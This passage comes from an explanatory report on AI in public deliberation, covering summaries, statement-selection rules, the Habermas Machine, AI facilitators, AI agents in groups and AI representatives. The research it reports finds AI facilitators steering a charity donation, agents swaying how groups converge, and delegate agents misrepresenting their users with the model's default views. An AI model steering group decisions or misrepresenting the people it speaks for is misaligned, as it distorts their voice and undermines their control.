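| Total approval | 18% | 5% | about 95% |
| Approval in the least favourable political group | 15% | 4% | about 94% |
| Software's rating of the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | about 85% |

So a platform that ranks by total approval could represent most of the people it misses by giving up about 5 per cent of its score. In theory the loss could be far larger, and a slate of eight might keep only an eighth of its bridging score. Revel and colleagues prove a better limit for people who fall into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members approve of. With $\gamma$ groups, $\gamma$ comments are enough to meet the condition, and the other places can go to the highest-scoring comments. A slate of $k$ comments then keeps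 at least $(k-\gamma)/k$ of the best possible score, or five-eighths with eight places and three groups.

Meeting the condition required little sacrifice in practice because one or two comments were enough on every question. This is less reassuring for pluralism, since the other six or seven places carried no guarantee. Hafid and colleagues therefore prefer the balanced version, which covers every place.

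Both studies also depend on estimated votes. Remesh estimates how likely each person is to agree with the comments they never saw, and the researchers counted anything above 50 per cent as approval. Revel and colleagues suspect that the text-rating software may have scored so well because it and the vote estimates both favour longer comments. Hafid and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on complete votes from 174 British groups of five, which the Habermas Machine's designers had collected. The broad pattern held, except that choosing by total approval did best when the slate had only one opinion. This is useful support, though groups of five have little need for software to shorten their list of opinions.

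Two of the measures deserve more suspicion than the vote estimates. Hafid and colleagues use the median political group because a single badly served group could otherwise dominate the score, but a pluralist most wants to know about that group. In the street's second slate, every disabled resident is unrepresented and the median group still scores a perfect 0 per cent. The threshold for near-duplicates causes a similar problem. "Close it to cars" and "guarantee disabled access" have no supporters in common, but the rule treats them as near-duplicates because the 29 traders reject both, which brings their distance down to 0.71. Small minorities will often look alike on this measure because most people disagree with all of them. DiverseBJR beat the ordinary balanced rule at every threshold the researchers tried, so its advantage doesn't depend on the threshold of 0.8. Even so, a council should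 read some of the pairs the software marks as duplicates before relying on it.

### What an AI summary leaves out

A selected statement at least keeps its author's words, which a summary may not. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the early trials of AI summaries, using Anthropic's model Claude. The trials used a 2018 Polis discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the area's 65,000 residents took part. Polis already produced an automatic report, but experts needed dozens of hours to turn it into something a mayor could read.

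Claude's summaries agreed with the team's own analysis but were sometimes unclear. In one, Claude described a group as having "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which doesn't tell a mayor whether the group wanted more or less help for addicts. Small and colleagues warned that models could invent details and that political bias could skew what the models emphasised. They also said that any summary, by a person or a machine, must leave something out. These were pilot trials, so they showed what could go wrong but not how often it would happen.

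*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes a much larger test, DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, and five were open, such as how to change tipping. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and compared it with a second summary. The criteria were how well the summary reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these judgments, and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

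The overall scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. To look for bias against minorities, the researchers compared how well the summaries represented minority opinions with how well they represented all the others. They defined a minority in two ways. For two questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. For all ten questions, they used software to find opinions whose text was unlike the rest.

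| Definition of a minority opinion | Question | Gap on the 0 to 1 scale | Equivalent on the 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer thinks most people disagree | Trump administration tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| The writer thinks most people disagree | How AI has changed your life | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| The text is unlike the others | All ten, on average | 0.036 | 0.29 |

Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001, so chance doesn't explain the result. The result supports Small and colleagues' warning about skewed summaries. On tariffs, the gap was about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

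The gap is harder to interpret. The second definition almost guarantees some difference, because an opinion that resembles few others will also resemble a summary of those others less. DeliberationJudge may also be biased towards giving unusual opinions lower scores, and the people who wrote the minority opinions never rated the summaries. All the summaries came from language models, so a council can't tell from these figures whether an officer who summarised the same comments by hand would have treated minorities any better.

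The first version of Claude that Small and colleagues used could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so they had it summarise comments in batches and then merge the results. A later version could read the whole Bowling Green discussion at once. The models in DeliberationBank read up to 1,000 opinions at once, so input limits matter much less now. But their average scores rose until the input reached about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The DeliberationBank researchers see this as a failure to use the extra material. It could equally be a modest success, since a summary that represents 300 people as well as another represents 100 has to cover more opinions.

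Sources conflict on whether the order of comments affects AI summaries. An abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* on Stanford's website lists sensitivity to input order as a risk, and Enríquez and colleagues repeat it as a finding. The paper's own test doesn't support this. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent pattern in whether comments near the start or end got better coverage. That test measured coverage by position in the list, so shuffling the same comments might still change the summary. Order can matter in other tasks, as it did in Chooi and colleagues' preliminary test.

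### Using one model to check another

Small and colleagues proposed a way to catch omissions. A model would rate how well a summary represents each comment, and an editor would then check the comments with the lowest ratings. They had some reason for optimism, because a language model given a person's earlier votes was almost perfectly calibrated when estimating whether that person would agree with a new comment. When it put the chance at 90 per cent, people agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

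Judging a summary on someone's behalf has proved harder. In the DeliberationBank study, general-purpose language models did the same rating task as the human participants. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. DeliberationJudge averaged about 0.48, and the next best model about 0.20. Some of the shortfall must come from the human ratings, because each came from one person and people with similar views can rate the same summary differently.

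The trained judge did much worse on new subjects. On two questions outside its training, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with people's judgments fell to between 0.05 and 0.23, depending on the criterion. GPT-4.1, a larger model, did no better after the same training, with correlations between roughly zero and 0.16. Councils mostly consult people on subjects that no judge model has been trained on, so they would be using the judge where it performs worst.

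DeliberationJudge was better at ranking the models that wrote the summaries. Its ranking of five models correlated with the human ranking at 0.60 on how well they represented people, and higher on the other criteria. Five models is a small sample, but the result gives some support for using DeliberationJudge's scores to compare models on familiar topics, and much less for using them to decide whether a particular resident has a fair complaint.

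An editor could still use low ratings to choose which comments to reread, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, but a high rating shouldn't reassure anybody. Small and colleagues also suggested showing summaries to the participants and asking for corrections, which avoids the problem because people judge for themselves whether a summary represents them.

### Comments that allow more than one reading

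Checking a summary against each comment assumes that someone knows what the comment means. In the study of 1,260 comments on the US food-benefits rule, Najera and colleagues treat disagreement between models as a sign that a comment has several fair readings. They ran four models repeatedly on each comment, counted the theme each model chose most often as its vote, and sorted the comments by how the votes were divided.

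| How the four models read a comment | With their own themes | With 17 expert categories |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The idea is to send the disputed comments to a person. If the models use their own themes, the last two rows contain about 85 per cent of the comments, so an agency would save little work. With the expert categories, those rows contain 266 comments, which an official could read in a few days, though the categories hide some of the disagreement.

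In the audit, Najera and colleagues tried five wordings of the same instructions and measured the theme labels two runs had in common as a share of all the labels either run used. The average was 13 per cent for the same model under different wordings and 3 per cent for different models. These figures understate the overlap, because "food access" and "access to food" count as different labels. But when the researchers grouped labels by meaning, the models still often chose different themes. These results cast doubt on Small and colleagues' view that topic labelling is the safest use of a language model. Small and colleagues had found Claude's topics largely stable as they adjusted their instructions, though they didn't test this rigorously.

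They also tested what happens when people and models see each other's readings. One human annotator and the four models labelled 40 comments separately, then saw the other labels and could revise their own. The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the revised labels matched a reading that a model had offered, and nine gave a reading that no model had offered. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed nine labels each, always to a reading that another model had given.

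One of the 40 comments came from a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin, who wrote about growing food insecurity and families who live far from shops. The models moved towards labels about access to food, while the annotator chose food insecurity, a broader problem that none of the models used as a label. An audit limited to cases where the models disagree would miss a comment like this if they agreed. It would also be sensible for officials to read each comment before they see the models' labels, because the annotator often adopted one. This precaution would take almost no effort, although a single annotator can't show how other readers would behave.

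### Errors and unavoidable choices

Better models should remove some of these faults. Hafid and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to pick a fixed number of opinions, but it sometimes returned too few, so they left it out of their main comparison. Better models also seem to sort comments into the expert categories more accurately. In the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same category as the researchers for 70 per cent of a checked sample, GPT-5.4 for 63 per cent, Llama 3.3 for 55 per cent and Mistral Medium for 41 per cent. The strongest models are now well ahead of all four, so errors like these should be less common. Invented details may be rarer too, but neither DeliberationBank nor the audit measured them.

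The minority gap, by contrast, was between 0.031 and 0.040 under the text-based definition for all 18 models in DeliberationBank, which ranged from one small enough to run on a phone to the leading systems of 2025. If lack of skill were the cause, the leading systems should have had a much smaller gap. The instructions may explain part of it. The researchers asked for "an overall summary of the comments", and a model that devotes most of its words to common views is following that instruction. Asking the models to give every minority view its own sentence would show how much of the gap comes from the instructions.

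Some of it would remain under any instructions. Suppose 270 of 300 residents make the same argument about a bypass and the other 30 each make a different one. A page that explains all 31 arguments properly gives most of its space to a tenth of the residents. If space is instead divided by how many residents make each argument, each of the 30 gets a few words at most. A better model could not make one page do both, so the council has to decide what the page is for.

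Readings of a single comment differ partly because some systems allow only one label per comment. Someone must then choose between "burden on small stores" and "inventory waste", even if both are fair and the model could identify both. Najera and colleagues would keep every model's label, with the model's name, so that an official can see the alternatives. For summaries, Small and colleagues suggested instructing the model to cite the comments behind each claim. The official can then look up what residents wrote, although citations don't help find comments that the summary left out.

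## Experiments with AI mediators that write group statements

Researchers have to show a group the statement itself to learn whether people would accept what software wrote on their behalf, or whether reading it would change their minds, because recorded opinions don't include reactions to it. Google DeepMind ran the best-known of these experiments, so much of the evidence about AI mediators comes from a company that builds the models.

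### Training a model on what groups approve

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the forerunner of the Habermas Machine. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK, put them in groups of four or five, and asked each person to write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted statements from these opinions. Everyone in the group then rated their agreement with each draft and its quality on 7-point scales.

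The researchers used the quality ratings to train the model further on its best drafts. They ignored agreement at this stage, because they wanted the model to keep writing statements that took different positions. They then trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two statements a person would agree with more, given only the question and that person's opinion. In use, the first model writes 16 drafts, the reward model predicts each member's agreement $u_i$ with every draft, and the system picks the draft with the highest value of

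$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied people. At 0 the formula is the utilitarian average. It becomes Nash welfare as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the Rawlsian rule as $\alpha$ grows without limit. The choice among these rival ideas of fairness made no measurable difference here to people's average agreement or to the lowest agreement in a group. Bakker and colleagues think statements chosen for their average appeal already took account of both sides. The 16 drafts may also have been too alike for the rule to matter.

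The system's statements beat those of the same model without extra training in more than 70 per cent of comparisons. About half the discussions began with the group split on the question, and in 41 per cent of those, one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from everybody.

The model wrote some statements without seeing one or two members' opinions, and this was not disclosed. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the 7-point scale, so the system was responding to what people wrote. But the drop was small enough that a council looking only at approval ratings would struggle to notice that its software had left someone out.

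A statement can also omit a point that most members made. In one group, chosen at random from the divided groups, one person wanted lower speed limits, another wanted lower limits only in built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model wrote that limits were "currently appropriate" and called for stricter enforcement and more education about fast driving, but it didn't propose the lower limits in built-up areas that two of the three had asked for.

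### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine gives members a chance to object to such a statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
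2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 so that members have several statements to choose from.
5. Members rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
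6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The machine drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and members rank those too.
7. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated elections therefore only narrow the set of candidate statements, and members' own rankings decide which one wins. Members never see one another's words or talk to one another. They may be franker as a result, but they also miss the chance to build trust.

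Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election did more than any other component to produce statements that groups endorsed. In the system's forerunner, by contrast, training on good drafts raised agreement more than choosing between drafts did. If the election matters most, councils should pay most attention to the accuracy of the predicted rankings and to the voting rule, which Chooi and colleagues criticise for favouring majorities. The drafts matter too, because the rule can only choose among statements the model writes. The designers prevented exact duplicates but took no other special steps to make the drafts diverse.

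### Human mediators and members' criticisms

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings, but members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers put more weight on speed than on this preference, since the machine took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

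Members' criticisms improved the statements. In three rounds of experiments, members preferred the revised statement between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like a statement more simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test in which all 245 participants wrote criticisms but the machine drafted some of the statements without using them. The statements that used the criticisms ranked higher. Giving members some agency over the text therefore helped the group reach consensus in these experiments.

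### Did the machine bring groups together?

Before and after each session, members rated their agreement with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

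Another 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups became no less divided. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation reduced division in a way that exposure to other views did not. People in the comparison groups could not reply to one another, although the paper's summary says they "directly exchanged views". The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. The effect may also not depend on AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged about as much in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

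### How minorities fared

The study reports three results about minorities, and later accounts have stressed different ones. The first statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave them more weight than that. Members' own opinions, however, tended to shift towards the majority. These results are compatible, because the first two are about the text and the third is about what people thought afterwards.

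To measure each side's weight in the text, the researchers used software that places writing on a scale from "no, I disagree" to "yes, I agree". They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions would produce the group statement's position. The average minority was 29 per cent of its group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. For example, if the majority's opinions were at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the minority's at 20, the first statement would be at about 63 and the revised one at about 58. The minority's weight probably rose because the first statement leaned towards the majority, which gave the minority more to criticise.

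This influence is real, but the figure is an average and covers only how far the text leans towards yes or no. A statement can move towards the minority by adding a "however" and still leave out the minority's main reason. The comparison with human mediators had no round of criticism. In that comparison, 155 outside raters saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human ones in whether they included the minority view.

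The majority opinion gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority opinion did in 20 to 26 per cent. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't shift further towards the majority, so repetition of the majority view probably didn't cause the shift. The majority may have had better arguments, or some people may have moved once they could tell where the group stood. The study's results are consistent with both explanations. The risk for a council that cares about pluralism is that it reads a balanced statement and wrongly assumes that the minority is as large as before, or that it is content because the text is balanced.

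### A representative sample of the UK

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Over three weekly sessions, groups used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and groups again became less divided.

Separate groups also moved in the same direction on several questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Evidence was weaker for shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero, and opinions on Brexit didn't move.

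A council would want to know whether people reached these views by deliberating or because the machine's statements swayed them. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards "yes" when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis was exploratory. Every group in the assembly also discussed the nine questions with the same machine, so the shifts can't be compared with those in groups that deliberated without it.

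The assembly also worked in small groups, while consultations are much larger. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. An advantage is that people could inspect the result at every stage. But if one person at every table held the same view, 100 residents would share it and each would be outnumbered nine to one. If the tables' statements left that view out, the later stages could not recover it.

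### A live discussion about real money

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put AI facilitators into live conversations. Their 879 participants worked in groups of three. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. The researchers then gave the charities $7,200. Groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went, so members had a reason to converge.

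A first study, with 204 people, compared three language models that had only a brief instruction to help the group agree. A second, with 675 people, compared two facilitators, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no facilitator. One facilitator summarised the discussion. The other looked for problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it found one.

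| Average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before and after (0 to 100) | 52 to 81 | 50 to 82 | 51 to 78 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Inequality in members' messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
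| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly. There was little room for improvement, because in at least half of the discussions without a facilitator, all three members ended with practically the same split. Agreement is also a less suitable measure for the problem-spotting facilitator, which stepped in most often when a group seemed to agree too quickly. If it slowed such a group down, it followed its instructions, but this would look like a failure on the agreement score. Palomo Hernández makes a similar complaint about the Habermas Machine.

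The facilitators do seem to have changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. An equal split among three charities would give each about 33 per cent, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share. Parisi and colleagues call this *algorithmic steering*, meaning a change in a group's decision that comes from the system and not from the members' views. The analysis was exploratory and made 18 comparisons (nine charities with two facilitators), of which about one would look significant by chance at the 5 per cent level. The result for the Global Fund for Women was much stronger (p < 0.001), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

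In the transcripts, the facilitators often repeated splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. This may have shifted the result by making those splits a starting point for the rest of the group. A facilitator could therefore influence the outcome without favouring any charity, just by repeating one member's proposal. A human chair might do the same, but the experiment had no human facilitators for comparison.

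Participants preferred the discussions with a facilitator. In explaining why, they mentioned inclusion in 196 comments, saying for example that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard. But members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and Parisi and colleagues call this an *illusion of inclusion*.

The evidence for an illusion is weaker than the name suggests. The comments about inclusion came from people explaining why they liked a facilitator. When everybody rated each round, people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more, but their survey had no question about trust. The number of messages is also a rough measure of influence, since one persuasive message can influence a group more than six unpersuasive ones.

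The experiment is a stronger reason for caution about relying on what users like. In the first study, people preferred the two models that wrote the most, and one of them, GPT-5 mini, wrote nearly six times as many words as the three group members combined. Some of this preference may come from enthusiasm for AI in general. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a later charity experiment that adjusts for this enthusiasm by subtracting what people said beforehand they expected of AI facilitation from their later ratings.

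### AI agents as ordinary members

AI can influence a group without having a special role in it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 play a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. Players earned more when their description resembled their partner's. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many. The researchers varied the share of AI agents from none to 75 per cent and measured how similar the descriptions were at the end.

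In a group of 21 people and three agents, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more similar than in a group with no agents. When a third of the members were agents, similarity fell by 23 per cent, because neither side fully adopted the other's way of describing the shape. With 18 agents, or 75 per cent of the group, similarity rose to slightly above that of the all-human group, but the people had moved towards the agents' way of describing it. Players used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. The people in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description, although they had helped to produce it.

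The agents prevailed because they were copies of one model. They began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so players kept seeing the same phrasing from different partners, and no agent had to persuade anyone. When the researchers told agents to adopt their partners' wording more readily, the agents had less influence on the ideas behind the final descriptions, but the group still converged about as well.

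The exact percentages deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues ran only one group for each share of agents, and the group with the most agents included only six people. Another group with the same mix might have settled differently. The task was also to describe a shape, which did not involve anyone's values. Thresholds also vary between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports the size of the committed minority needed to overturn an established convention in groups made up entirely of AI agents. Of the seven models with a clear threshold, it was 20 per cent for two and 30 per cent or more for five, compared with 21 to 25 per cent for people.

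The mechanism is more likely than the numbers to hold in other settings. If hundreds of residents used assistants built on the same model to write to a council, their comments might share phrases and framings that few of the residents would have chosen, and anyone who measured only agreement would conclude that the town was united.

### Why the experiments reached different results

| | Habermas Machine | Charity discussions | Description game |
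|---|---|---|---|
| How people took part | Private writing | Live text chat | Writing in changing pairs |
| Role of the AI | Writes the group's statement | Facilitates | Takes part as a member |
| Special training | Yes, on people's ratings | No, instructions only | No, instructions only |
| Outcome | Endorsement and opinions | Division of a donation | Similarity of wording |
| Reward for agreeing | None | More say over the donation | Higher pay |
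| Compared with | Human mediators, or rating others' opinions | Talking without AI | A group without AI |

The comparison groups probably explain much of the difference in results between the Habermas Machine and the charity facilitators. People who only rated one another's opinions came no closer to agreement, so the machine had an easy standard to beat. Among people who discussed charities without AI, agreement rose 29 points in five minutes, which left little room for a facilitator to raise it further.

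The outcomes also differ. A mediator that writes text can look for wording that both sides accept, using vague language if necessary. This doesn't work for a budget, because every dollar for one charity is a dollar less for another. An AI mediator might therefore do well at drafting a town's shared principles but add little when the town divides up its spending.

Special training helps, at least for written statements. Bakker and colleagues' trained model beat the same model given only instructions, and a small reward model trained for the Habermas Machine outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2024. Current models are far stronger and may have closed that gap. Parisi and colleagues note that their results might also have been different if their charity facilitator had been trained on how groups fared instead of on what individual users liked.

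### Learning, compromise and steering

When a group converges, its members may have learned something and now hold a new view for reasons they could explain. They may have compromised, accepting the statement but keeping their own views. Or the mediator may have steered them, so that a different mediator given the same opinions would have led them to a different position. These can overlap, as when a person learns from an argument she heard only because the mediator repeated it.

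The Habermas Machine's users seem to have sometimes moved towards the group's view and sometimes kept their own view but preferred the group's wording. They reported that their view had moved closer to the group's after 30 per cent of rounds, and that it hadn't changed after 60 per cent. But in 67 per cent of rounds they chose the group's statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 27 per cent of rounds, people said their view was the same and still preferred the group's statement. It may have expressed their view better than their own text had, or they may have liked that it made room for other people's concerns.

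The 30 per cent could reflect learning, but the researchers asked about it straight after the discussion, when people may still want to go along with the group. Asking again a month later would be a better test, as would asking people to explain the other side's reasons. Researchers could also use Niemeyer and Dryzek's measure of inter-subjective rationality, since a group can score well on it without converging.

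In the charity discussions, some of the agreement was probably compromise, since a group that agreed had more influence over the donations. Many real committees have the same sensible reason to settle, but agreement reached this way is weak evidence that members came to see the charities differently. In the description game, people surrounded by agents adopted wording they didn't much like because they were rewarded for matching the majority, so the high agreement there was a sign of pressure.

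Steering is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can change the mediator and hold the opinions constant. A council could give the same comments to two mediators built on different models and show each statement to a random half of the residents. If the two halves ended up with different views, the difference would come from the mediators. Similar views would offer only limited reassurance, since models trained on similar text can lean the same way.

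## Experiments with AI agents that speak for individuals

Unlike the AI agents in the description game, an AI representative has a *principal*, the person on whose behalf it states views, argues or votes. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed such agents in 2018 under the name *augmented democracy*. His website *Augmented Democracy* describes digital twins, software agents that would let people take part directly in many decisions. In the talk transcribed in Amara's *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he calls the elected representative a bottleneck, because anyone who captures that person, or the way people choose them, captures the democracy. But he considers it naive to have citizens vote on every bill instead. Few people have time to study them all, and a twin could do part of that work. A twin could also support one party's plans for schools and another's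 for roads, so someone who likes both wouldn't have to choose between the parties' packages.

Predicting a person's vote is much easier for an agent than stating or arguing for their view, because the agent only has to get the answer right. Stating the view also requires knowing the person's reasons, and arguing for it requires knowing which concessions they would accept. For example, an agent might correctly predict that a trader on the shopping street would vote to keep it open to traffic. If somebody then proposed closing it after the morning deliveries, the agent would need to know whether she was worried about deliveries or about customers who drive.

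### Predicting how someone would vote

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers usually judge AI representatives by how well they match people's own answers. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports a test of this kind from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 people chose between pairs of proposals from the candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on data from half the participants, and the models then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The models were right about 70 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They usually did better than a rule that assumed everyone prefers the proposals of their own side's candidate.

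These predictions are less personal than the phrase "digital twin" suggests. Two people with the same details would get the same prediction, so the agent couldn't reflect whatever made either of them unusual. The models were also more accurate for liberals and graduates than for others. These models are now old, and *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites evidence that models predict individuals better, and with less bias, when they have more information about each person.

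The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers scored each proposal by how often people chose it. Scores from 5 per cent of the participants matched the full group's scores poorly, with an $R^2$ of about 30 per cent. When the researchers added predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants, the $R^2$ rose to about 75 per cent. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, so the predictions can help an official learn which proposals are popular even when some agents misrepresent the residents they vote for.

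*From Delegates to Trustees* also considers agents that would serve people's interests even when this conflicts with their current preferences. This would weaken people's control over their agents, because they can check a delegate's vote against their own opinions much more easily than they can check a claim about what is good for them.

### Judging an agent by the outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge an agent by its effect on the group's decision. An agent represents someone well if the group reaches an outcome worth as much to its members as the one they would have reached with that person taking part. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that copying a person's words is the wrong test. It asks too much, because spelling and style rarely affect the outcome, and too little, because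 small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion. They measure the shortfall as

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how the people themselves would behave, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the group behaves when agents replace one or more of them. The procedure $\tau$ turns behaviour into an outcome $\omega$, $Q$ is how much each member values the outcome, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the size of the difference between the two cases. The maximum is taken over procedures, so an agent has to do well under every procedure considered.

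Jarrett and colleagues tested this on one step of the Habermas Machine's process, in which members criticise a draft statement. They had records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. They trained language-model agents on most of the discussions, then replaced one or all of the critiques in the rest with the agents' own. A separate model estimated how much each person would agree with the revised statement. Using trained agents barely changed the estimate, whereas using untrained ones clearly lowered it.

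In one discussion, a participant supported some sort of tax on the wealthy but warned that a severe one would make them leave. The larger trained agent made the same point. The smaller one wrote that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", which would have left out the participant's only objection.

When the researchers replaced just one critique, it made little difference which agent wrote it, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that are unlike the others. If agents are judged by outcomes, then an agent can pass the test by saying anything at all when the group would have ignored the person anyway. The formula guards against this by covering many procedures, but the experiment used only one. The participants also never said whether the agents' critiques were fair to them. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulating a procedure before people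 use it, and don't recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

### Agents that deliberate while their users are away

Habermolt, the public platform described earlier, lets agents act for real users:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file, its *memory*, which it uses in every deliberation.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks for new deliberations, joins those its memory seems to cover, and writes a short opinion. Users can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews them on that topic first.
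3. The agent ranks the statements competing to become the group's position, and can add one if an important view is missing.
4. The Schulze method picks a winner. When an agent adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents return.
5. Each week the platform emails users one of their agent's recent actions, which a language model has picked as the likeliest to misrepresent them. The user can edit the text, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it.

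When Low and colleagues wrote their report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations, or about 15 opinions per agent, so delegation let a small number of people enter many discussions. But a user's ranking can include a statement that neither she nor her agent has read.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, but didn't directly measure their accuracy. On a scale where 1 means practically the same, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions.

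This is good reason to suspect that the model fills gaps in its memory with its own usual answer. The comparison is far from conclusive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Some of the similarity could also arise because users agree with one another, though that probably doesn't explain 36 identical openings.

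Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each statement represented each agent better than an ordinary one-step summary did, and how easily a policymaker could act on it.

| Method | Better than the ordinary summary: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Actionable, 1 to 5: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
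| Habermolt's agents write and rank | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Ordinary one-step summary | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |

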